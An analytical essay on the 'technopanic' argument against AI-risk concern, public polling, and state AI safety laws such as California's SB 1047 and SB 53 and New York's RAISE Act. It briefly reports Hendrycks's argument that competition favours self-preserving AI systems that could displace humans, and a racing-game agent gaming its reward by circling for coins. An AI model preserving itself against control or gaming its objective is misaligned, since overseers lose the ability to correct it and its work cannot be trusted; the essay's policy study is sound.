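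Thierer's confidence that this was a panic rested partly on a forecast. In a July 2022 article on science fiction, he wrote that "the vast majority" of computer scientists and other experts thought claims about machine superintelligence "wildly overplayed", and that there was "no possibility" of machines gaining human-equivalent knowledge any time soon. He cited a handful of sceptical authors but no survey. The article gave the estimate of the threat that his 2012 paper lacked, but the estimate was much too confident. Hinton and Bengio disagreed publicly within a year, and AI has since advanced far faster than the article implied. The forecast matters because waiting for actual problems is a much safer policy if the dangerous systems are many decades away.

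### The panic cycle

A paper from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, gave the idea of a fear cycle a timetable. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, divide every technology panic into four stages:

- trusting beginnings: few people know the technology, and fear is low until campaigners raise the alarm;
- rising panic: threatened industries, journalists and politicians spread the fear, up to a "height of hysteria";
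- deflating fears: the public adopts the technology and learns that the campaigners exaggerated;
- moving on: people ridicule the old fears, and the campaigners find a newer technology to attack.

Grady and Castro drew their historical cases from printed books, recorded sound and films. The *Boston Globe* reported in 1884 that two 14-year-old boys had run away from home after reading dime novels. In the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for suicides and a murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro placed generative AI, which produces text, images or music, at the stage of rising panic. They advised policymakers to hold off on all new laws aimed at it until the last stage.

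Some of their corrections are useful. For example, *Vice* announced that GPT would affect 80 percent of American workers' jobs, but according to the research behind the headline, about 80 percent of workers could have at least 10 percent of their tasks affected. They also concede that some past concerns were valid, and that harms sometimes did not occur because society and markets adapted to the risk.

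The advice to wait is harder to defend. By Grady and Castro's own account, the alarm over novels had begun by 1817 and faded in the early twentieth century, and the one over recorded sound lasted from the 1900s to the 1940s. A legislature that followed this advice could wait for decades. If the danger were real, the last stage of the cycle might never come, because the cycle doesn't allow for an alarm that turns out to be right. Grady and Castro chose three cases in which they think the alarm turned out to be wrong.

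Even those cases include some justified complaints. The composer John Philip Sousa, who thought "mechanical music" would ruin singing, also asked whether manufacturers could copy a composer's work without paying, which Grady and Castro call a legitimate issue. Congress settled it in 1909 by giving composers a royalty. That was early in the panic by Grady and Castro's chronology, and the record industry grew anyway. They call the fear of job losses "clearly unfounded" by the 1940s, but sound films had put thousands of cinema musicians out of work around 1930.

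The paper's section "This Time Is Not Different" corrects the technology critic Tristan Harris's claim that nobody had ever panicked about bicycles. Newspapers had said that bicycles drove people insane. Harris's mistake has no bearing on whether AI differs from bicycles.

### The 2024 primer

The fullest statement of the argument as applied to AI came a year later in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, from the newly formed Abundance Institute. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) set out to document technopanic rhetoric about AI, explain who gains from it and trace its effects on policy. Nirit Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher who studies technology journalism, and Taylor Barkley was the institute's director of public policy.

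They begin by saying that calling the response to AI a technopanic "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless", a qualification that critics tend to overlook. They accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI have argued levelheadedly. They object to scare tactics that crowd out sober discussion. This is fair, but they don't always keep to it. Later they suggest that doomsday talk may do more damage than "the real probability of an AI overlord", without saying what that probability is.

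They offer four telltale signs of panic in a piece of writing:

- quasi-religious language about godlike technology or the end times;
- repeated references to dystopian films and television, followed by open or implied sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the machines;
- calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research, military intervention or global government;
- a tendency to ignore the costs of the measures proposed.

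Some of their examples fit well. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, called for an indefinite ban on AI and a "Butlerian Jihad", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote that "panic is necessary" and suggested that activists vandalise the headquarters of Microsoft and OpenAI.

Only the fourth sign is a fault of reasoning. The first two concern style, and the third concerns how drastic the remedy is, which depends on how bad the problem is. These three signs don't help to distinguish a false alarm from a true one expressed in overblown language. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also list as extreme rhetoric a passage by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He argues that competition among AI systems will favour those that preserve themselves, and that people have incentives to hand more and more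 power to systems they cannot control, until AI displaces humans as the dominant species. One possible objection is that developers select systems for being useful and obedient, so the analogy with natural selection may fail. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the argument without answering it.

#### Who promotes the panic

The primer uses Weiss-Blatt's classification of the people who spread alarm. "Panic-as-a-Business" describes those who say that a godlike AI will wipe out humanity and that all resources should go to preventing it. She has in mind Yudkowsky and the organisations of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. "AI Panic Marketing" describes companies that say they are building a godlike AI and seek admiration for how much they spend on controlling it. In July 2023, for example,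 OpenAI announced that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and promised a fifth of its computing power to the problem.

Several AI researchers support the second charge. François Chollet, then at Google, said that making people fear your work is a good way to convince them it is powerful. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thought the talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already causing. But Bender's objection leads to a different policy, because people who worry about discrimination and surveillance usually want more regulation of AI now. They side with the primer against the extinction letters but disagree with it on much else.

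The marketing theory is plausible for some companies, but it explains much less about Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, or about professors with nothing to sell. A company that advertises its product as a possible cause of extinction also invites regulators to restrict it. The company might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford, but the primer's argument would need evidence of that in each case.

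#### The role of the media

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues trace the shift in coverage to February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Before that, they say, articles were mostly about copyright and cheating at school. By June, *Time* had "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Stories like these attracted readers. An editor at the *Guardian* reported that his feature on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as the one on its best cases. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also blame shrinking newsrooms, which leave reporters no time to do better, and "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates what a technology can do as much as its salesmen do.

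All this supports the view that journalists cater to an anxious public. The paper also claims that extinction got most of the attention while other risks were neglected. It cites striking headlines as evidence but doesn't count how many articles were about extinction and how many were about jobs, fraud or copyright.

They call the alarm "unprecedented" and contrast it with the earlier backlash against Facebook, when nobody accused Mark Zuckerberg of endangering the species. But they also reproduce Grady and Castro's diagram and predict from it that "at some point, the hysteria calms down". That prediction relies on earlier panics, which are a weaker guide the more this alarm differs from them.

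#### Actual harms

Their main advice to policymakers is to legislate on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". They also ask officials to recognise technopanics and educate the public, and they praise Senators Chuck Schumer and Bill Cassidy for studying the subject patiently.

Legislating in response to actual harms is a reasonable default for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but as a universal rule it is stricter than Thierer's earlier position, which allowed precaution against some catastrophes. The primer makes no such exception. It also applies the rule inconsistently. It objects to Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023, although the Italian regulator acted over privacy, and to Senator Josh Hawley's proposals for lawsuits and licences, which he defended partly as protection for children and personal data.

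They support the advice with history. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end by the close of the century unless a single world government monopolised the major weapons of war. Governments ignored him. The authors say the world has since managed nuclear risks in a "multistakeholder, voluntary, and (mostly) peaceful manner". Humanity did survive without a world government, but binding treaties, international inspectors and strict national licensing played a large part, and all were introduced before any terrorist had built a bomb. The nuclear example is therefore a good argument against Russell's remedy, but it gives little support for waiting until the harm is actual.

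### Replies to the charge of panic

People who work on AI safety usually answer that their worry comes from how engineers build these systems. A developer gives the system an objective, and the system finds its own way of meeting it. An AI told to maximise its score in a racing game may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, instead of finishing the course. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a signatory of the pause letter, said that designers don't know beforehand what the best solution to their stated objective will look like. People who work on AI safety fear that a far more capable system with control over something important could go wrong in the same way.

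This argument doesn't establish that extinction is likely. Companies test their systems and correct many such faults, and much more would have to go wrong for AI to end humanity than for a boat or car to go in circles. But a critic still has to give reasons to think that companies will keep being able to correct these faults. Hinton said that the danger was real and "not just fear-mongering". Bengio said that with an existential risk "we may have one chance", which repeats Bostrom's objection to trial and error.

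The Future of Life Institute cited a precedent to answer the complaint that a pause would halt progress. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on safety rules, and biotechnology then advanced enormously. The institute added that its proposed pause would cover only the largest training runs and would be too short for rivals to catch up. Asilomar is a good counterexample to the idea that precaution always stifles a technology. It is a weaker guide to whether a pause in AI would have worked, because the biologists were a fairly small scientific community and the AI companies were competing for a huge market.

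Others objected to guesses about their motives. O'Callahan (2023), a software engineer who signed the letter, wrote that he had not signed it because he admired Elon Musk, wanted to build hype around language models or wanted to give one company an advantage over another. This is direct evidence of his own motives, though it doesn't settle what other signatories wanted. He also found most arguments against the pause shallow, including the assumption that any resulting regulation must be worse than the alternatives.

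A later open letter, from employees of the leading AI companies, avoided most of what the primer criticizes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes its wide support to a distinction between preparing to slow AI development and slowing it immediately. The employees also did not describe the full extent of the existential threats, so people who doubted those threats could sign. Checking the letter for religious language or *Terminator* references would reveal little about whether such preparations are wise.

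### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked some of the signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones connected to their university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

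Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. The respondents signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Their worries included disinformation, fraud, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies.

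Weiss-Blatt and colleagues rightly emphasize these answers, which show that the many eminent people who signed a letter about "nonhuman minds" did not generally expect extinction. But they overstate their case when they say that the signatories' concerns were not centred on extinction "at all", because a few signatories' concerns were. James Koppel, a programming researcher, argued that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful AI.

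The primer also omits the respondents' views on pace and regulation. Every respondent thought the pace of AI development was wrong, and none would leave AI entirely to the free market. Three, including Vardi and Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year at OpenAI, raised the idea, with varying certainty, of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulation had made aviation both innovative and safe. The respondents had mostly ordinary worries and still wanted firm regulation, which counts against the theory that fear of extinction produces the demand for it.

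The study can't show how common such views were. About a quarter of those contacted replied, and the 37 respondents were less than 0.1% of all signatories. Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote the paper for a class, admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They also sampled only signatories of the pause letter. The second statement, released two months later, was a single sentence about extinction, so it is much harder to argue that its signatories had something else in mind.

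### What the polls show

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues use opinion polls to argue that the rhetoric frightened the public. Their best evidence comes from a question Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and 2023 about whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. They report that the share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 to 56 percent, though Monmouth University (2023) gives the second figure as 55 percent.

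The dates are a bigger problem than the extra point. A list of surveys compiled by the research group AI Impacts dates the second poll to January 2023. That was before both open letters and the Bing conversation that the authors treat as the turning point, so none of these can have caused the rise. Something else must have caused it during the previous eight years, which included a good deal of talk about dangerous AI and the arrival of ChatGPT. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*, noted that 55 percent of Americans in the same poll already wanted a federal agency to regulate AI roughly as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

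The timing of their other main figure fits better. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. The letters came out in that period, but so did a flood of new AI products, and the poll can't separate the two. Pew has continued to ask the question, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the results:

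| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The alarm has not subsided as the primer predicted. The primer set no date, so one can't say the forecast has failed, but three years at about the same level is not what one would expect from the cycle. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026.

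Grady and Castro's explanation for the forecast, that fear would fall as people used the technology and discovered its benefits, has held up less well than the forecast itself. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), the survey found that 49 percent of Americans used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, but 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expected a positive one. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes growing use and worsening opinion. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll thought AI would do more harm than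 good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year before.

Fear of extinction has followed a different course, and for a while it fit the forecast better. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By late 2024 the figure was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. YouGov (2025) reported that it rose again during 2025. Other worries have grown more steadily. Pew found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

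The public may still be wrong. A lasting fear can be as mistaken as a brief one, and people may be worrying about jobs because of headlines. "Panic" is also an odd word for some of the answers. In a poll described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. That result would put little pressure on politicians to act on extinction.

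### What the bills were about

The last step of the primer's argument is that panic produces laws. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that legislators had introduced over 90 AI-related bills by midsummer 2023, and that by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. The two counts come from different trackers, so the rate of growth is uncertain, but the number clearly rose steeply. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues say that many of the earlier bills proposed extensive regulation, but they give only totals, with no breakdown by subject.

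Most state bills of this period dealt with ordinary problems. Some aimed to stop people from faking candidates' voices or making pornographic images of real women and girls. Others aimed to prevent discrimination by software that screens job applicants, set rules for state agencies' own use of AI, or establish a committee to study the subject. In March 2024 Tennessee protected singers against imitations of their voices, and Utah required some businesses to disclose when a customer was dealing with a machine. Some of this legislation responded to events such as the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Bills like these address actual harms, as the primer says lawmakers should.

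Very few bills dealt with how companies train, test and secure their most powerful models, which suggests that fear of extinction did not drive the legislation. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues partly concede this when they write that most governments had "yet to act" on the extreme proposals and that some lawmakers were responding to risks "more mundane" than superintelligence. Their own examples are also mundane. When Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta about the release of its LLaMA model, they listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment.

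A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Talk of extinction may have drawn press attention to AI, and legislators unconcerned about superintelligence may then have found it a good time to introduce bills on deepfakes. But ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, which would probably have got their attention anyway. Separating the two causes would require examining what sponsors said when they introduced their bills, or comparing legislatures that heard a lot about extinction with others that did not, and the primer does neither.

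They have better evidence about the executive branch, especially in Britain. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that his government was looking "very carefully" at the extinction statement. Weeks later the government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead a new taskforce on advanced AI. Hogarth had proposed outlawing work on "God-like AI" outside a single secure facility. The taskforce tested companies' models and did not pursue that plan. Their American example is weaker. A report for the State Department, published in early 2024, compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction and recommended outlawing models above a certain level of computing power. But the department had commissioned it in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and Congress did not adopt the recommendation.

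California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was the clearest exception among the state bills. Its sponsor wanted to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful models.

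## State AI safety bills, 2024 and 2025

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill changed a great deal before both houses of the California legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Critics and supporters often described different drafts, so a claim about the bill that was true in the spring could be false by the time Newsom decided.

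### What the final bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

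The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included:

- the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
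- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm if the model only supplied information an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. It did not define "mass casualties".

The state's Attorney General could sue developers who broke the rules. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

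### The duties on Thierer's scale

Critics mainly argued that the bill turned the precautionary principle into law. Thierer's 2012 scale, which runs from prohibition to adaptation, is a convenient way to test that claim.

| Duty in the final bill | Place on the scale |
|---|---|
| Do not release a model, or put it to commercial use, if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibition, but only of dangerous models |
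| Before training, protect the model against theft and misuse | Anticipatory regulation |
| Before training, build a way to shut the model down | Anticipatory regulation |
| Write a safety protocol, follow it and review it every year | Anticipatory regulation |
| Before release, test for critical harm and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Anticipatory regulation |
| From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year | Anticipatory regulation |
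| Cloud companies: identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Anticipatory regulation |
| Publish the protocol and the audit, with secrets removed | Resilience (transparency) |
| Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours | Resilience |
| Let employees report dangers without retaliation | Resilience |

No part of the bill relied on adaptation, the mildest response. The bill was precautionary in the weak sense that it imposed duties before any harm of this kind had occurred. Developers had to look for dangers and take reasonable care to prevent them, and in court the Attorney General would presumably have had to show that they had failed to do so. The bill was not precautionary in the strict sense, because developers did not need official approval for a model or have to prove that it posed no danger.

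The February draft came closer to the strict version. It let developers avoid most of the duties only if they declared, before training, that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who became one of the bill's best-known critics, pointed out in his Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that this is very hard to do for a model that does not exist yet. Developers who could not make the declaration could still train the model under the extra duties.

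### Checking the claims

In June, Thierer signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) opposing the bill, as did Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. On 27 August, R Street and seven other groups asked Newsom for a veto in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). Ball wrote his February essay while at the Hoover Institution, but Lawfare later introduced him as a Mercatus research fellow while the bill was still pending.

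The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, also campaigned hard against SB 1047. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, urged founders to call their representatives. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused the firm and the start-up investor Y Combinator of spreading falsehoods. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) later compared several of the critics' claims with the bill's text.

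In the table, "accurate" means true of the final bill.

| Claim | Made by | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must guarantee that nobody can misuse their models | International Center for Law & Economics, Midha | Wrong | The final duty was reasonable care. A previous draft required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty |
| A developer who is mistaken about a model's safety commits a felony | Ball | Wrong | Perjury requires a deliberate lie |
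| A developer who lies to the regulator could go to jail | Midha | Earlier draft only | The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury |
| Developers must pay fees to a new Frontier Model Division | International Center for Law & Economics | Earlier draft only | The August amendments abolished the division |
| Cheaper models count if they perform as well as the largest ones | Ball | Earlier draft only | The final test was operations and cost |
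| Anyone who modifies a covered model comes under the law | Andreessen Horowitz | Wrong | Only those who train or fine-tune above the thresholds were developers |
| Developers need a "kill switch" even for models they no longer control | Andreessen Horowitz | Earlier draft at most | The wording was ambiguous until August |
| An equally capable model could escape the rules because it was cheaper to train | International Center for Law & Economics | Accurate | The bill used the price of computing power when training began |
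| The bill creates new civil liability | Andreessen Horowitz | Accurate | The state could seek penalties that did not exist before |
| Nobody needs a licence or permission | Wiener | Accurate | No agency approved models |
| The large laboratories had already promised to do the testing | Wiener | Accurate | But they had not promised everything else in the bill, such as yearly audits |
| The state can sue only if a catastrophe occurs | Wiener | Wrong | When he wrote, careless safety practices were enough. Under the final text, so was an imminent threat |

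*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists most of the August changes. Calvin, who wrote it, worked for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which supported the bill. Even the critics who had misread the draft deserve some credit for these changes. Brookings thinks the false claim about guarantees probably helped get "reasonable assurance" replaced with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries.

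The AI company Anthropic asked for the largest concession, which limited penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat. This removed much of the bill's power to punish carelessness before anyone was hurt.

#### Start-ups

Wiener said that the bill covered only large laboratories. This was mostly true, because very few start-ups spend $100 million on computing power for one model. But the bill had no exemption for young companies, so a start-up that did spend that much would have had the same duties as Google.

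Andreessen Horowitz argued that start-ups routinely passed the $100 million threshold, citing some that had raised well over that amount from investors. But the threshold applied to spending on computing power for a single model. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number would at least triple within a year. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to companies fine-tuning a model that the law already covered, whereas Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained the three models from scratch.

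Midha thought the bill would soon reach small developers because better methods would let them match the largest models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The February draft might well have covered those developers. But by June, when he said this, using fewer operations would have exempted them.

The firm's argument about cost was better. A large company already has lawyers to handle audits and yearly statements, while a start-up that crosses the threshold has to hire them. This would have put the few start-ups in that position at a disadvantage, although a company that spends $100 million training a model can probably afford the legal fees.

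#### Open models

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, were the hardest case. Ball wrote in February that the bill would "effectively outlaw" new ones. In April he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) that it could make releasing frontier open models "nearly impossible", because developers would have to monitor users and be able to cut them off. Midha predicted that open research in the United States would be "completely crushed".

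These predictions were wrong about the final bill. It required a shutdown switch only for models the developer still controlled, not for copies on other people's computers. Ball had better grounds for his prediction in February, because the draft he was reading was much stricter.

Releasing a model openly would still have carried more legal risk than keeping it private. According to Brookings, people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model was dangerous without its safeguards, a jury might have decided that releasing it openly showed a lack of reasonable care. Thierer and his fellow signatories called the bill "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. That could have happened if frontier models became dangerous enough, but they presented it as certain. Wiener's assurance that the bill "does nothing to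 stifle" open models was also wrong, because it ruled out that possibility.

The final text also appears to have contained a drafting error. Developers were responsible for some modified copies of their models, including fine-tuned ones. But the definition of a fine-tuned copy covered only fine-tuning that both used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded cheaper fine-tuning, which is an easy way to remove safeguards. A court might have corrected this, since the bill was to be interpreted liberally, but the critics were right that parts of the bill were unclear.

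#### Development or misuse

R Street and its allies accepted that the August amendments were made in good faith, but said the changes did not address the "fundamental problem" that the bill regulated "model development instead of misuse". That description of the bill is accurate, and the objection is more serious than most in the table. R Street and its allies wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI. Andreessen Horowitz added that making weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes.

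Punishing the offender works badly for the harms on the bill's list. A terrorist may not care about prison, and no defendant could pay for thousands of deaths. Steven Shavell thought liability alone would fail when defendants couldn't pay for the harm they caused. The developer is often the only party that can test the model beforehand. But a developer can't know everything users will do, and it would be unfair to hold it responsible for all their actions. The bill tried to address this by requiring reasonable care and excluding harms to which the model had not materially contributed.

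Wiener and Brookings both said that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under existing law, which makes the bill look both less burdensome and less necessary. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts with users often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. Even if they do, most of the harm the bill was aimed at would be physical.

R Street's letter also called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had used an AI model to cause mass casualties. That was true in August 2024, but Thierer's own exception for uranium does not depend on past casualties. The letter then quoted a study's conclusion that language models "cannot learn independently" and so pose no existential threat. But a model would not need to learn independently to help a criminal with a weapon, and the bill did not require a threat to humanity's existence.

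### Newsom's reasons

Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Finally, he wanted regulation based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

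Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which Thierer and Barkley opposed, but he rejected much of the free-market case. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", contrary to their primer's advice to legislate only on actual harms. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and thought a law for California alone might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

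His reasons also support different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a good law would cover more developers, including the start-ups that Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect. His complaint about basic functions is reasonable for a law on hiring or lending, where the harm depends on how people use the software. It is weaker for a law on weapons and cyberattacks, because the same general-purpose model can summarise emails for one customer and help another to attack a power grid.

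### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener's office lists the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as one of the group's leaders. Wiener drew on the group's work for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and its whistleblower protections, but drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown switch, the audits and the checks on cloud customers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency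 office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

The new law also replaces the undefined term "mass casualties" with a numerical threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

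Legislators had further weakened the bill while it was before them. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they responded to objections by removing a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Most of SB 53 belongs under resilience on Thierer's scale and, as one might expect, some critics objected less. Ball thought the drafters had shown restraint and respect for technical reality. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs praised some provisions for start-ups, but complained that the law still regulated how companies develop AI.

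The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that had signed R Street's veto letter, also opposed SB 53. Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* quotes the group's analyst, who complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". That is true of any disclosure law, including the kinds that Thierer's own framework recommends as an alternative to stricter regulation. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without transparency rules, companies might have an incentive to put growth before safety.

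There is still little evidence on how SB 53 is working. The largest developers have published the frameworks it requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework. The dispute shows how the law can work without an auditor, since outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework. But they could not see its internal tests, and the law leaves enforcement to the Attorney General. The state keeps incident reports confidential, and its first public summary of them is not due until 2027.

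No developer seems to have published what complying with SB 53 costs. It is probably little compared with the cost of training, because most of the companies had already published similar frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, although critics of SB 1047 had predicted that companies would leave. That is weak evidence about what would have happened under SB 1047, since SB 53 requires much less of them.

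### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047, though it did not require a shutdown switch. It barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

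Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban on deployment, adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created an office within its financial regulator to oversee the largest developers.

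Andreessen Horowitz objected to the RAISE Act as well as to SB 53. Its lawyers argued, as the firm had against SB 1047, that states could not constitutionally burden a national market in this way. The firm also helped fund a campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor. Thierer and the firm increasingly wanted Congress to override state AI laws altogether. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so there is no record yet of compliance or cost.

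### Colorado and discrimination

The free-market critics object to much more than laws about catastrophe. One example is Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* describes it as the country's first comprehensive AI law, and as mostly about discrimination. The act applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money or rent them a home. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Businesses using the systems also had to assess a system's likely effects, tell people when it was helping to make the decision, and give them a chance to appeal.

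People can worry about biased hiring software without believing in superintelligence, but critics still objected to the law. They said that it was vague and costly for small companies, and that existing civil rights law already banned discrimination. These objections would apply to almost any law that imposes duties before harm occurs. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, called the law a "cautionary tale for the nation" in an article for *Reason*.

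These objections may be good, but they do not depend on anyone having panicked. They are also hard to reconcile with the advice to legislate on actual harms, since discrimination is one. The critics can answer that Colorado regulated the risk of discrimination instead of punishing discrimination itself. R Street made the same objection to SB 1047, and it would apply however common the harm was.

Thierer had a stronger point about the drafting. According to the summary of his article, legislators had rushed the law and were "scrambling to fix their own mistakes". Polis had reservations when he signed it and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 legislators could not agree on changes, so they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general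 duty of care and the impact assessments. It keeps the requirement to tell people about automated decisions, and lets them ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and request a human review.

Colorado's experience is good evidence that a legislature can pass an AI law before knowing how to make it work. The original version of the law never took effect, so the case doesn't support the claim that it damaged innovation.

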